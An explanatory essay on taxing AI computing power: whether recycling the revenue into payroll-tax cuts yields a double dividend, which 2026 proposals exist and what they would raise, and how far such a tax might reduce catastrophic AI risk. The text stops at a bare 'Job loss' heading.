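# Compute taxes and the double dividend: when recycled revenue yields a second gain

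## What a double dividend is and what a compute tax would be

A compute tax is a tax on the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its supporters expect it to reduce the harm that AI may do. Some also expect a second gain, because a government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Economists call such a pair of gains a double dividend. Since the early 1990s they have argued over whether pollution taxes yield one, and much of that argument also applies to compute taxes.

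A government could charge AI developers for every hour that a specialised chip spends training a new model, and use all of the revenue to lower the payroll tax, the tax on wages that in the United States pays for Social Security and part of Medicare. The tax is 15.3 percent of wages for most American earners, split between employers and employees, according to the Tax Foundation (2026), a research group in Washington. If the charge raised $10 billion a year and taxed wages came to $10 trillion, both round numbers for illustration, the swap would lower the rate to 15.2 percent. Economists would call the swap revenue-neutral because the government's total revenue would stay the same. The first dividend would be less harm from AI. The second would be what people gain from the lower tax on work minus what the new charge costs them, and it is far from obvious that this would be more than zero.

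### Taxes that correct and taxes that distort

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm that one more unit of it does to other people. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Suppose that an hour of chip time costs a developer $3 and does $1 of expected harm to everyone else (both figures are invented). Without a tax, the developer buys every hour that is worth more than $3 to it. An hour worth $3.50 gains the developer 50 cents but does $1 of expected harm to others. A $1 tax raises the price to $4, so the developer gives up that hour and society is 50 cents better off. The developer still buys hours worth more than $4, and the government collects $1 on each.

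A tax on wages usually has the opposite effect, because ordinary work does no harm that needs discouraging. Suppose a worker is paid $40 an hour, which is what her labour is worth to her employer. With no tax she would work 40 hours a week. A tax of $10 an hour leaves her with $30, and she cuts back to 36 hours, so the government collects $360. The four hours she no longer works were worth $40 each to her employer, and she would have worked them for between $30 and $40 an hour. On a graph of wages against hours, the lost value is a triangle $10 high and four hours wide, with an area of ½ × 10 × 4 = $20. The worker is therefore $380 worse off, while the government gains only $360. Economists call the $20 difference the excess burden of the tax, or its deadweight loss.

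The triangle grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so each further dollar of revenue costs more than the last. If the tax rises to $11 and the worker responds in the same proportion, she works 35.6 hours. Revenue rises by $31.60, and the triangle grows from $20 to $24.20. The extra $31.60 therefore costs her $35.80, or about $1.13 per dollar.

That last figure is the marginal cost of public funds, or M for short: what society gives up when the government raises one more dollar. If a tax changed nobody's behaviour, M would be 1. When taxes distort people's choices, M is often above 1, though Johansson and Kriström, in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, note that it can also be below 1. They report that the economist William Vickrey, who studied the New York subway's deficit in the 1950s, put the cost of covering it from city taxes at $1.30 per dollar raised. For the American income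 tax, Fullerton and Metcalf (1998), in *Environmental Taxes and the Double-Dividend Hypothesis*, cite estimates of about $1.35. Other models give much lower figures, so the $1.13 in the example is plausible.

The same arithmetic works in reverse when a tax falls. At an M of 1.13, a payroll tax cut that costs the government $10 billion is worth about $11.3 billion to workers. The extra $1.3 billion makes the swap attractive, but people can easily mistake it for a free gain.

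### The double dividend

Gordon Tullock was perhaps the first to see the possibility. In a 1967 article, *Excess Benefit*, he wrote of taxes on harmful activities that "it is quite possible that the government revenue will be 'free'", as quoted by Fullerton and Metcalf. In 1984 David Terkla estimated that American taxes on particulates and sulphur oxides could reduce the excess burden of other taxes by $1 billion to $5 billion. He set the taxes to match pollution limits already in force, so they would have raised revenue without raising prices further. Some later writers overlooked how much his result depended on this. Concern about global warming then made the idea politically important. *The Double Dividend Issue* (Bosello, Carraro and Galeotti, 1998) describes how carbon tax rates high enough to make a real difference looked unacceptable to voters, so economists suggested using the revenue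 to cut other taxes. The term "double dividend" seems to come from Pearce (1991), in *The role of carbon taxes in adjusting to global warming*.

People soon used the term for claims of very different strength. Goulder (1994), in *Environmental Taxation and the "Double Dividend"*, sorted these claims into three forms, which economists still use. His definitions rest on what he calls gross cost, the welfare lost when taxes change, leaving out any benefit from reduced harm. In the chip example, the 50 cents that the developer loses on the abandoned hour is a gross cost, and the dollar of avoided harm is left out.

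Write C(lump sum) for the gross cost of a new tax when the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone, and C(tax cut) for its gross cost when the government cuts a distorting tax instead. The three forms are then:

- Weak: C(tax cut) < C(lump sum). Cutting a distorting tax is cheaper than sending out equal payments.
- Intermediate: C(tax cut) ≤ 0 for at least one distorting tax. Somewhere in the tax system there is a tax so costly that replacing it with the new one costs nothing, or less than nothing.
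- Strong: C(tax cut) ≤ 0 for a typical distorting tax, such as the income tax.

Suppose the $10 billion training charge has a gross cost of $3 billion if every citizen gets an equal cheque. Cutting the payroll tax instead saves the $1.3 billion worked out above and brings the gross cost down to $1.7 billion, so the weak form holds. The strong form fails because people are still $1.7 billion worse off before counting the reduction in harm.

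Hardly anyone disputes the weak form. It is nearly true by definition, since economists call a tax distorting only if raising the money in equal lump sums would do less economic harm. Goulder mentions one exception: if the "tax" is already a subsidy, cutting it further may do damage. The intermediate form is more modest than the strong form, but it gives the new tax less support. A government with one unusually wasteful tax has good reason to replace it anyway, and could do so with a tax unrelated to pollution or AI.

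The main dispute is over the strong form. Bosello and colleagues trace this dispute to a 1994 paper by Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij, who showed that a pollution tax can discourage work because it raises prices, which reduces what wages can buy. Goulder (1998), in *Environmental Policy Making in a Second-Best Setting*, calls this loss the tax-interaction effect and the gain from cutting other taxes the revenue-recycling effect. He expects the loss to exceed the gain under plausible assumptions. He was somewhat more guarded in his 1994 guide. Theory and most computer simulations weighed against the strong form, but he judged the theoretical case against it "not air-tight", and one of the models he compared showed a gain.

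Whether the gross cost is above or below zero matters, according to Goulder, because a costless tax would spare policymakers a difficult measurement. They would need to know only that the swap does some good, whereas if it costs $1.7 billion, they must show that the reduction in harm is worth more than that. The point applies with some force to AI, because it is hard to put a confident dollar figure on the harm from one more training run.

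The tax can still be worthwhile if the second dividend fails. If the training charge prevented $4 billion of harm, the swap in the example would still leave society $2.3 billion better off. Fullerton and Gravelle (1999), in *The Irrelevance of the Double Dividend*, argue that the number of dividends doesn't matter, since four of them may add up to less than a single large one. The first dividend is not guaranteed either. Schöb (1996), in *Evaluating tax reforms in the presence of externalities*, showed that the accompanying tax cut can increase the activity that the new tax discourages. For instance, a payroll tax cut that leads people to work longer hours might also increase the use of AI at work. Schöb thought it reasonable to expect pollution to fall when a green tax replaces part of a labour tax, but estimates of the first dividend should include this offsetting effect.

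### What a compute tax would fall on

"Compute" is the AI industry's shorthand for computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Developers use it to train models and to run them.

Training produces a language model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers. Chips process huge amounts of text and other data, changing the parameters a little at a time so that the model's predictions improve. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. Training can occupy many thousands of chips for months, and the developer pays for it before selling anything.

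Running a model, called inference, means applying its finished parameters to a user's request. The model produces its answer in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Every answer takes more computing, so the cost recurs for as long as people use the model.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it processes. The rule fits models that use all their parameters for every token, which many current models do not. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it processes afterwards. It would have to process 30 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it.

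The effect of a compute tax therefore depends on what is taxed. A tax on training raises the cost of creating a new model but not the computing cost of answering one more question with an existing one. A token tax, charged on the units of text or other output that a model processes and its provider sells, directly raises the cost of each answer. Taxes on chips or on data centres' electricity affect both training and answering. Proposals differ on which of these they would tax.

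*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses "compute tax" to mean a tax on computational resources or on the ownership of computing hardware, and classes it as a tax on capital. It classes a token tax that only final consumers pay as a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood consider the token tax the better source of revenue while people still account for most consumption, because a compute tax would discourage investment in AI infrastructure. They think compute taxes are suited mainly to a later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb a growing share of its resources.

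Korinek and Lockwood ask only how to raise revenue. In a footnote, they set aside taxes meant to reduce AI's social harms and its existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. This limits how far their conclusion applies. If training the most capable models endangers other people, then discouraging some of it is the purpose of the tax, and the reduced investment is no longer simply a loss. Korinek and Lockwood list taxing activities that harm others among the standard lessons of tax theory. Environmental economists have spent decades studying taxes that both reduce harm and raise revenue, but they had coal and petrol in mind, so judging a compute tax requires their work as well as Korinek and Lockwood's.

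### Two uses for the revenue

Fullerton and Metcalf argue that a proposal for a new environmental tax is incomplete until it specifies how the revenue will be used. Supporters of compute taxes propose two uses: lowering taxes on labour and funding AI safety research, which studies how to make AI systems reliable and keep them under control.

Only the first of these can yield a second dividend in the strict sense. A lower payroll tax shrinks the triangle of lost work, and the three forms above describe how large that gain might be. Public spending on safety research leaves the triangle unchanged. It could further reduce harm from AI, depending on how good the research is, but a government could get the same benefit by funding the research from any other tax.

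Safety research therefore has to pass a different test. Each dollar spent on it could have cut the payroll tax instead, which was worth $1.13 in the example above, so the research should be worth at least about that much. Pigou reasoned similarly in 1928, arguing that governments should provide less of a public good when they pay for it with distorting taxes. De Bartolome (2014), in *Why Is Pigou Sometimes Wrong?*, considers this reasoning incomplete because the same distortion is likely to raise the public good's benefit as well as its cost. The $1.13 is thus a starting point, and the right figure for a particular research programme could be higher or lower.

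The government can also spend each dollar only once. If it puts half of the $10 billion into safety research, it has $5 billion left to cut the payroll tax, and the saving from lower labour taxes falls from $1.3 billion to about $650 million.

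## Compute taxes that have been proposed and how much they would raise

Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed many taxes on AI. Most of the proposals would spend the revenue on jobs, public services or cash payments, and few would use it to cut labour taxes or fund safety research. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), which categorises the options for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, includes taxes on data centres, chips, tokens and AI revenue, but has no entry for training. No bill before Congress appears to propose the swap described earlier, in which a tax on training is paired with a cut in the payroll tax.

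The choice of what to tax settles who pays, what the government has to measure and how companies can escape:

| Tax falls on | Who pays | What the government measures | How companies can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AI developers | Arithmetic operations or chip hours | Stay under a size threshold, relabel the work, train abroad |
| Chips | Buyers, importers or exporters | Number or price of chips sold | Keep old chips for longer, rent chips abroad |
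| Data-centre electricity | Data-centre operators | Kilowatt-hours on the meter | Build elsewhere, buy more efficient chips |
| Tokens | Companies that sell access to models | Number or value of tokens | Change how they count tokens |
| AI revenue | Companies that sell AI services | Sales | Bundle AI with other products, sell through affiliates |

### Training and chips

A training tax could use the count of operations described earlier. The model with 100 billion parameters needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 4.2 million hours to train it, which would cost $12.5 million at $3 an hour. A 10 percent tax on that cost would raise $1.25 million.

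Cloud companies could supply much of the data. They already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training or running models, according to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that favours token taxes. Developers that own their chips would have to report their own use, and the government would need a way to check those reports.

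Wale and a co-author suggested taxing the training of any model above a certain size, at a hackathon on slowing progress towards more general AI. Theirs is one of the few proposals aimed directly at training. A threshold spares universities and small companies, but it gives developers a reason to stop just short of it, or to train a model part of the way and call the rest a new project. The government would therefore have to add up all the computing that went into a model, including the computing used to train any earlier model it builds on.

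The line between training and running a model is also blurred. Late in training, a model attempts tasks that use the same kind of computing as answering a customer. If only training were taxed, developers would want to report as much of this work as possible as ordinary use.

Chips are easier to count than operations, and only a few companies design the best ones. The United States has already charged a 15 percent fee on sales of certain AI chips to China. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* describes the fee as technically an export control that still shows how a tax on AI's inputs could work. Bayesian Investor's blog essay *Compute Tax* (2026) argues for a temporary tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. The tax would pay for a safety net if many people suddenly lost their jobs to AI and tax receipts collapsed.

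A tax on new chips would not cover those already in data centres, but it would cover chips that have nothing to do with language models. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, asks whether a GPU that renders a video game should count. He expects any legal definition to be either so narrow that companies relabel their computing or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. His view seems too pessimistic for the largest training runs, which use thousands of specialised chips for months, but it is a fair objection to a general tax on hardware.

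### Data-centre electricity

Virginia has gone furthest, with a budget, signed by its governor at the end of June 2026, that taxes data centres 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they use from July 2026 until July 2028. The provision, item 3-5.24 #1c of House Bill 30, exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services (Greenberg Traurig, *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, 2026). The tax also covers electricity that operators generate themselves (Williams Mullen, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers*, 2026). Legislators counted on $1.2 billion from the tax to help fund the state's two-year budget (Andrews, *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax*, 2026).

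This is a very light tax on compute. If a chip and its share of cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the tax adds about 1.5 cents to a $3 chip hour, or half of 1 percent. Virginia also caps revenue from the tax at $600 million a year, which it would reach at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Above that, operators get the excess back in proportion, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. If they used 70 billion kilowatt-hours, the average tax after refunds would fall to about 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. A tax meant to discourage consumption would not normally get cheaper as consumption grows, but the legislature was mostly looking for a compromise. It had considered repealing a sales tax exemption on data-centre equipment, worth $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, and kept it.

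Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could pay for affordable housing, infrastructure and the protection of public land, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That revenue would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the amount that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated American data centres used in 2023. They use more now, so the tax would probably raise more than she projects.

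Leddy also describes a draft by Senator Ron Wyden, another Oregon Democrat, that would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts. Wyden has asked for suggestions on how to use the money, but wants to prioritise people harmed by AI's economic effects. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts would tax AI companies based partly on their data centres' energy use. The Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance among the uses for the revenue.

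Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that separating the electricity used for AI from the rest is much harder. An electricity tax also rewards companies for buying more efficient chips. That helps if the aim is to relieve the power grid, but a developer with more efficient chips could train a larger model on the same amount of electricity.

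### Tokens and AI revenue

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced with two colleagues on August 6, 2026. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens and 3 percent of their AI revenue, including certain transactions with affiliates.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise when it is higher. The measure used is U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and charities to hire people in fields such as child care and construction. Up to a fifth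 of the fund could go to job training each year. None of it would cut labour taxes or pay for safety research as such.

Casar explained in an interview, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, that the two calculations are meant to stop companies from changing what they count as a token. A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million at the 3 percent rate. The token calculation would matter only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion. That could happen if the company gave away much of its service and the law also put a market value on free tokens.

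In May, Casar (2026) called for a broader tax in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, based on both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. The August bill replaces computing power with revenue as the second measure, so training costs a company nothing extra under the bill until the company sells something.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a problem for any token tax because a business can run one on its own computers without buying tokens. Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, such a business would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax inspectors would then have to work out why a company employs fewer people than before. The House has not voted on the bill, which will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it becomes law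 first.

Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor, has proposed a tax on AI providers of less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and models that people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. He estimates that it would raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. At 50 cents per million, raising that much would require 20 quadrillion taxable tokens a year.

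Token prices fall quickly, so a fixed charge soon becomes a larger share of the price. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 percent to a price of $10 but doubles a price of 50 cents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate that prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year, which would soon make any fixed rate either trivial or ruinous. A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem. Kumaresan (2026) reported in *AI Tax Coming?* that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, has drafted such a tax, along with federal help for states to hire people who lose their jobs.

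Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, quotes his complaint that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Gates mainly wants to replace the income tax the government would lose if fewer people worked.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has outlined a sequence much like Korinek and Lockwood's, first taxing tokens sold to end users and later perhaps computing hardware, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The company presented these taxes as a way to capture some of AI's windfall and did not tie the revenue to a particular use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to Axios in May 2025 that 3 percent of AI companies' revenue could go to the government for redistribution.

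The proposal closest to a double dividend comes from Andrew Yang, a 2020 presidential candidate, who would tax AI instead of labor. "We should actually try to stop taxing labor," he said in an interview quoted by Angelo (2026) in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*. But he also wants to put the proceeds of a compute tax towards a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, according to MediaPost's *Will Advertisers Pay A Tax For Using AI?* (2026). Revenue spent on these payments could not also fund cuts in labor taxes.

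The economist Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees slower automation as the benefit of a compute tax, however the government uses the revenue. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes, quotes him as calling the tax "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation.

### Operations or tokens

Irwin and colleagues call a tax on operations one of the most serious alternatives to their token tax, and they set out the case for it. Governments already have some experience with counting operations. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 executive order by President Biden both used the number of operations in training as a rough guide to how capable and risky a model is. Operations may also be easier to audit than tokens, because a company can split the same text into more or fewer tokens, and many models produce reasoning tokens that users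 never see. A tax on operations can reach training directly, whereas under a pure token tax a developer could spend billions of dollars training a model, use it only in its own laboratory and owe nothing.

The first part of their reply is that tokens carry more information than a count of operations, which reveals little about how people use a model. A tax on tokens could have different rates for different kinds of model, though they admit that this would be technically challenging. Cloud companies would first try to verify token counts from outside the model, then fall back on a standard charge based on average use, and finally demand access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues describe the first two steps as unsolved problems, so for now an auditor would need the third, which companies are most likely to resist.

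The second part concerns efficiency. Suppose a model writes a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then halves the operations this takes. The website and the human work it replaces are worth as much as before, but a tax on operations would fall by half. Irwin and colleagues say that a token tax would stay the same.

However, this is true only of a fixed charge per token, and the proposed token tax is a percentage of the price. If competition forces the developer to pass its savings on to customers, the price and the tax both fall. A tax on operations, by contrast, becomes a larger share of the cost when chips improve. If new chips halved the $12.5 million cost of the training run described above, a fixed charge of $1.25 million would rise from 10 percent of the cost to 20 percent. A tax set as a percentage of the developer's computing bill would avoid this.

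The efficiency argument also assumes that the tax should follow the value of the work that AI replaces. This makes sense for Irwin and colleagues, who worry about unemployment and lost tax revenue. Following that value matters much less for a tax meant to restrain the training of dangerous models, provided that the number of operations is a reasonable guide to the danger. Irwin and colleagues see no conflict between the two taxes and would welcome a combination.

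### What a 10 percent tax would raise

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures that Fortune published in October. A 10 percent tax on that investment would raise about $74 billion, or about $67 billion if the tax led them to invest 10 percent less.

Even that is too high for a tax on AI computing in the United States. The $740 billion includes land, buildings, power equipment, Amazon's warehouses and computers that do other work, and some of it is spent abroad. Alphabet has told investors that about 60 percent of its technical investment goes to servers. After allowing for equipment abroad, perhaps half of the $740 billion would be taxable. This is a guess, because the companies do not publish the split, and it leaves out smaller builders such as Oracle.

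Training is a much smaller tax base. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development. Epoch AI researchers also found that the cost of training the most advanced models grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. If OpenAI's spending on research computing grew at that rate, it would reach about $29 billion in 2026. If OpenAI accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of such spending by leading developers, the total would be around $100 billion. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

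A 10 percent tax on this base would raise about $10 billion, but only if it covered experiments as well as the final training of released models. Epoch AI concluded that experiments and unreleased models accounted for most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A tax on released models alone would therefore raise less than half as much, and it would give developers a reason to classify more of their work as research.

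The government would not keep all of this money either. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, assumes that a tax on a particular product or activity reduces income and payroll tax receipts by roughly a quarter of the amount it raises. It reasons that a dollar a company pays in the new tax can't also go to wages or profits. The immediate loss might be smaller for a training tax, since OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali notes.

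With a quarter taken off, and with taxed wages again at a round $10 trillion, the three bases compare as follows:

| A 10 percent tax on | Base | Revenue | After the offset | Cut in the 15.3 percent payroll rate | Yearly saving on a $60,000 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investment by the four companies | $740 billion | $74 billion | $55.5 billion | 0.56 points | $333 |
| AI hardware in the United States | $370 billion | $37 billion | $27.8 billion | 0.28 points | $167 |
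| Training by leading developers | $100 billion | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.08 points | $45 |

The savings include the employer's half of the payroll tax, so workers would receive all of the money only if employers passed their share on in higher wages. Congress would also have to transfer the compute tax revenue to Social Security and Medicare to replace the lost payroll tax. It did something similar in 2011 and 2012, when it cut workers' Social Security tax by 2 percentage points and made up the difference from general revenue.

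Payroll taxes brought in about $1.75 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Revenue at the highest estimate in the table would replace about 3 percent of that, and revenue from the training tax about 0.4 percent. To replace payroll taxes entirely, a compute tax would have to raise about $2.3 trillion before the offset, more than three times what the four companies plan to invest. Yang's goal of ending taxes on labour would be even harder to achieve, since it would also mean giving up most of the income tax, which Angelo reports raised $2.6 trillion in 2025.

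Albrecht quotes Korinek as telling the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money", and these figures support that. Bayesian Investor wants the tax to help close a trillion-dollar gap that would remain after steep taxes on consumption, land and profits, but a 10 percent tax on everything the four companies invest would cover only about 7 percent of it.

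## How far a compute tax would reduce harm from AI

In the chip example, every hour of computing did $1 of expected harm to others, so the right tax was $1. Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably varies with how a chip is used. A compute tax can reduce harm only if AI does damage that developers do not pay for, if that damage rises and falls with the amount of taxed computing, and if developers respond to the tax in a way that makes AI safer.

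Faivre and Cen think some harms, such as lost privacy and discrimination, may be poorly suited to any tax. Strain on local electricity supplies is better suited because it grows with the power data centres draw. But many supporters of compute taxes worry more about a catastrophe or mass unemployment, and neither has such a simple link to computing.

### The price of a catastrophe

A company whose AI caused a catastrophe would lose its own business, but everyone else would bear most of the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a penalty due only after an existential disaster is useless, because nobody would be alive to pay it. As one remedy, it considers making developers put money in escrow before they release a model. A compute tax also collects money in advance, but it doesn't return the money to careful developers. The tax therefore rewards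 developers for using less computing, whether or not they use it safely.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much of this risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a fixed yearly risk of human extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of extinction is therefore about as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. That loss is smaller than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. A 2 percent risk is about as bad as losing 12 percent, so society should stop at once.

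Even if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, society should eventually stop running the AI, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How soon depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up", so the useful finding is how much the answer varies with small changes in the assumptions.

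His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and works out the highest risk worth taking. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200:

| γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
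| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones asks whether society should use AI at all, but his figures also give a rough estimate of the harm from a little more training, which is needed to set a tax. He values preventing one death at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost 340 million Americans $3.4 billion. If leading developers spend $100 billion a year on computing for training, a 10 percent tax would equal the expected harm if a year of training carried an extinction risk of about three in a million. If the risk were 1 percent, the expected harm would be $34 trillion and the matching tax would be 340 times the computing bill, which would amount to a ban.

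This calculation ignores everyone outside the United States and future generations. It also extrapolates from a value that economists infer from small risks, and it assumes that every hour of training is equally dangerous. Even so, it shows that a tax of around 10 percent makes sense only for a narrow range of beliefs about the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should want much stronger measures, while a tax is hardly worth the trouble if the risk is one in a billion.

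### What slower training would achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the danger from AI as the result of a race between three companies. They go through an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts half of its computing into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. Each takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

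Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He treats it as the top of a range starting at 25 percent. If the companies had to follow the common pace that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 percent.

A modest tax would achieve far less. Suppose a training tax led all three companies to move a tenth of the computing they use for capability research to serving customers. They would finish about 18 days later by Gan's equations, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 74 percent. The delay is short because the companies keep adding chips and because, in the model, four times as much computing only doubles the speed of research. But at Jones's value of a life, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion,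 so anyone who accepted Gan's assumptions would still want the tax.

The extra days help only because safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, delay would increase the danger in Gan's model, since people would be exposed to risky systems for longer. The tax could slow that learning, too. If the companies also cut their safety research by a tenth, the probability of catastrophe would barely change under the same equations, because the slower learning would cancel the benefit of the delay.

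Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research uses the same chips as capability research, that the two are hard to tell apart, and that real safety work can also make models more capable. Exempting safety research from the tax, the obvious remedy, would therefore give developers a reason to call more of their work safety research.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined when more expensive computing would make AI safer. In their model, identical competitors buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. A 1 percent increase in computing used for safety raises safety by α percent, and a 1 percent increase in computing used for performance raises performance by β percent. Each 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by θ percent, because more capable systems are harder to make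 safe. A higher price for computing increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax leads developers to cut both kinds of computing by 10 percent. If θ is 2, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster improve by about 5 percent. If θ is 0.5, they worsen by about 3 percent, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of slower progress. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably the more likely case, which favours the tax. They also acknowledge that researchers know much less about how computing improves safety than about how it improves performance.

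### Compute as a measure of danger

Even if slower progress is safer, the amount of computing used to train a model is an unreliable guide to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched a year from now with about 3.5 × 10²⁵. The charge per operation would have to rise almost threefold each year to keep the tax on that level of capability the same.

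This problem is less serious for a tax on whichever training runs are the largest at the time. The leading developers use both the better methods and more computing power, so their largest runs are still likely to produce the most capable models. The first company to train a model with a dangerous new ability also probably adds more risk than a second company that trains a similar one, though both would pay the same tax.

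Developers can also shift from training models to running them. A model often gives better answers when it reasons for longer, which takes more computing for each answer but no further training. A tax on training alone would encourage developers to rely on longer reasoning. In Gan's racing model, half of the danger comes from having capable models in use and half from training stronger ones. The even split is an assumption, but if it is even roughly right, a training tax misses a large part of the danger.

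A regulator could instead examine AI systems directly. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator decide whether a new system needs a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw it based on the results. They compare this with Pigouvian taxes in an economic model where developers are more optimistic than society about the risks. A developer's response to a tax depends on its private beliefs, so a regulator who cannot observe those beliefs cannot set the right rate. Testing and approval avoid this problem because the regulator decides whether the system is released. But their economic model is about releasing AI to the public, and a trial with users comes too late if the danger arises during training.

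### Harm that safety law already prevents

A tax should cover only the harm that other rules do not prevent. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

Suppose such laws cut the expected harm from a chip hour from $1 to 40 cents. The right tax is then 40 cents, and a $1 tax is too high. It stops a developer from using an hour that costs $3 before tax and is worth $3.50 to them, so society loses a gain of 50 cents to avoid 40 cents of harm.

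Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that requires large data centres to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This lowers the risk that households will pay for power lines and plants built for data centres that don't end up needing them. A compute tax that charged data centres for all of that risk would be too high, because the rule already makes them cover part of it.

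Safety rules may achieve less than they seem to, however, if developers respond by moving faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. A compute tax could still be useful alongside safety rules because it makes speed more expensive.

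### Job loss

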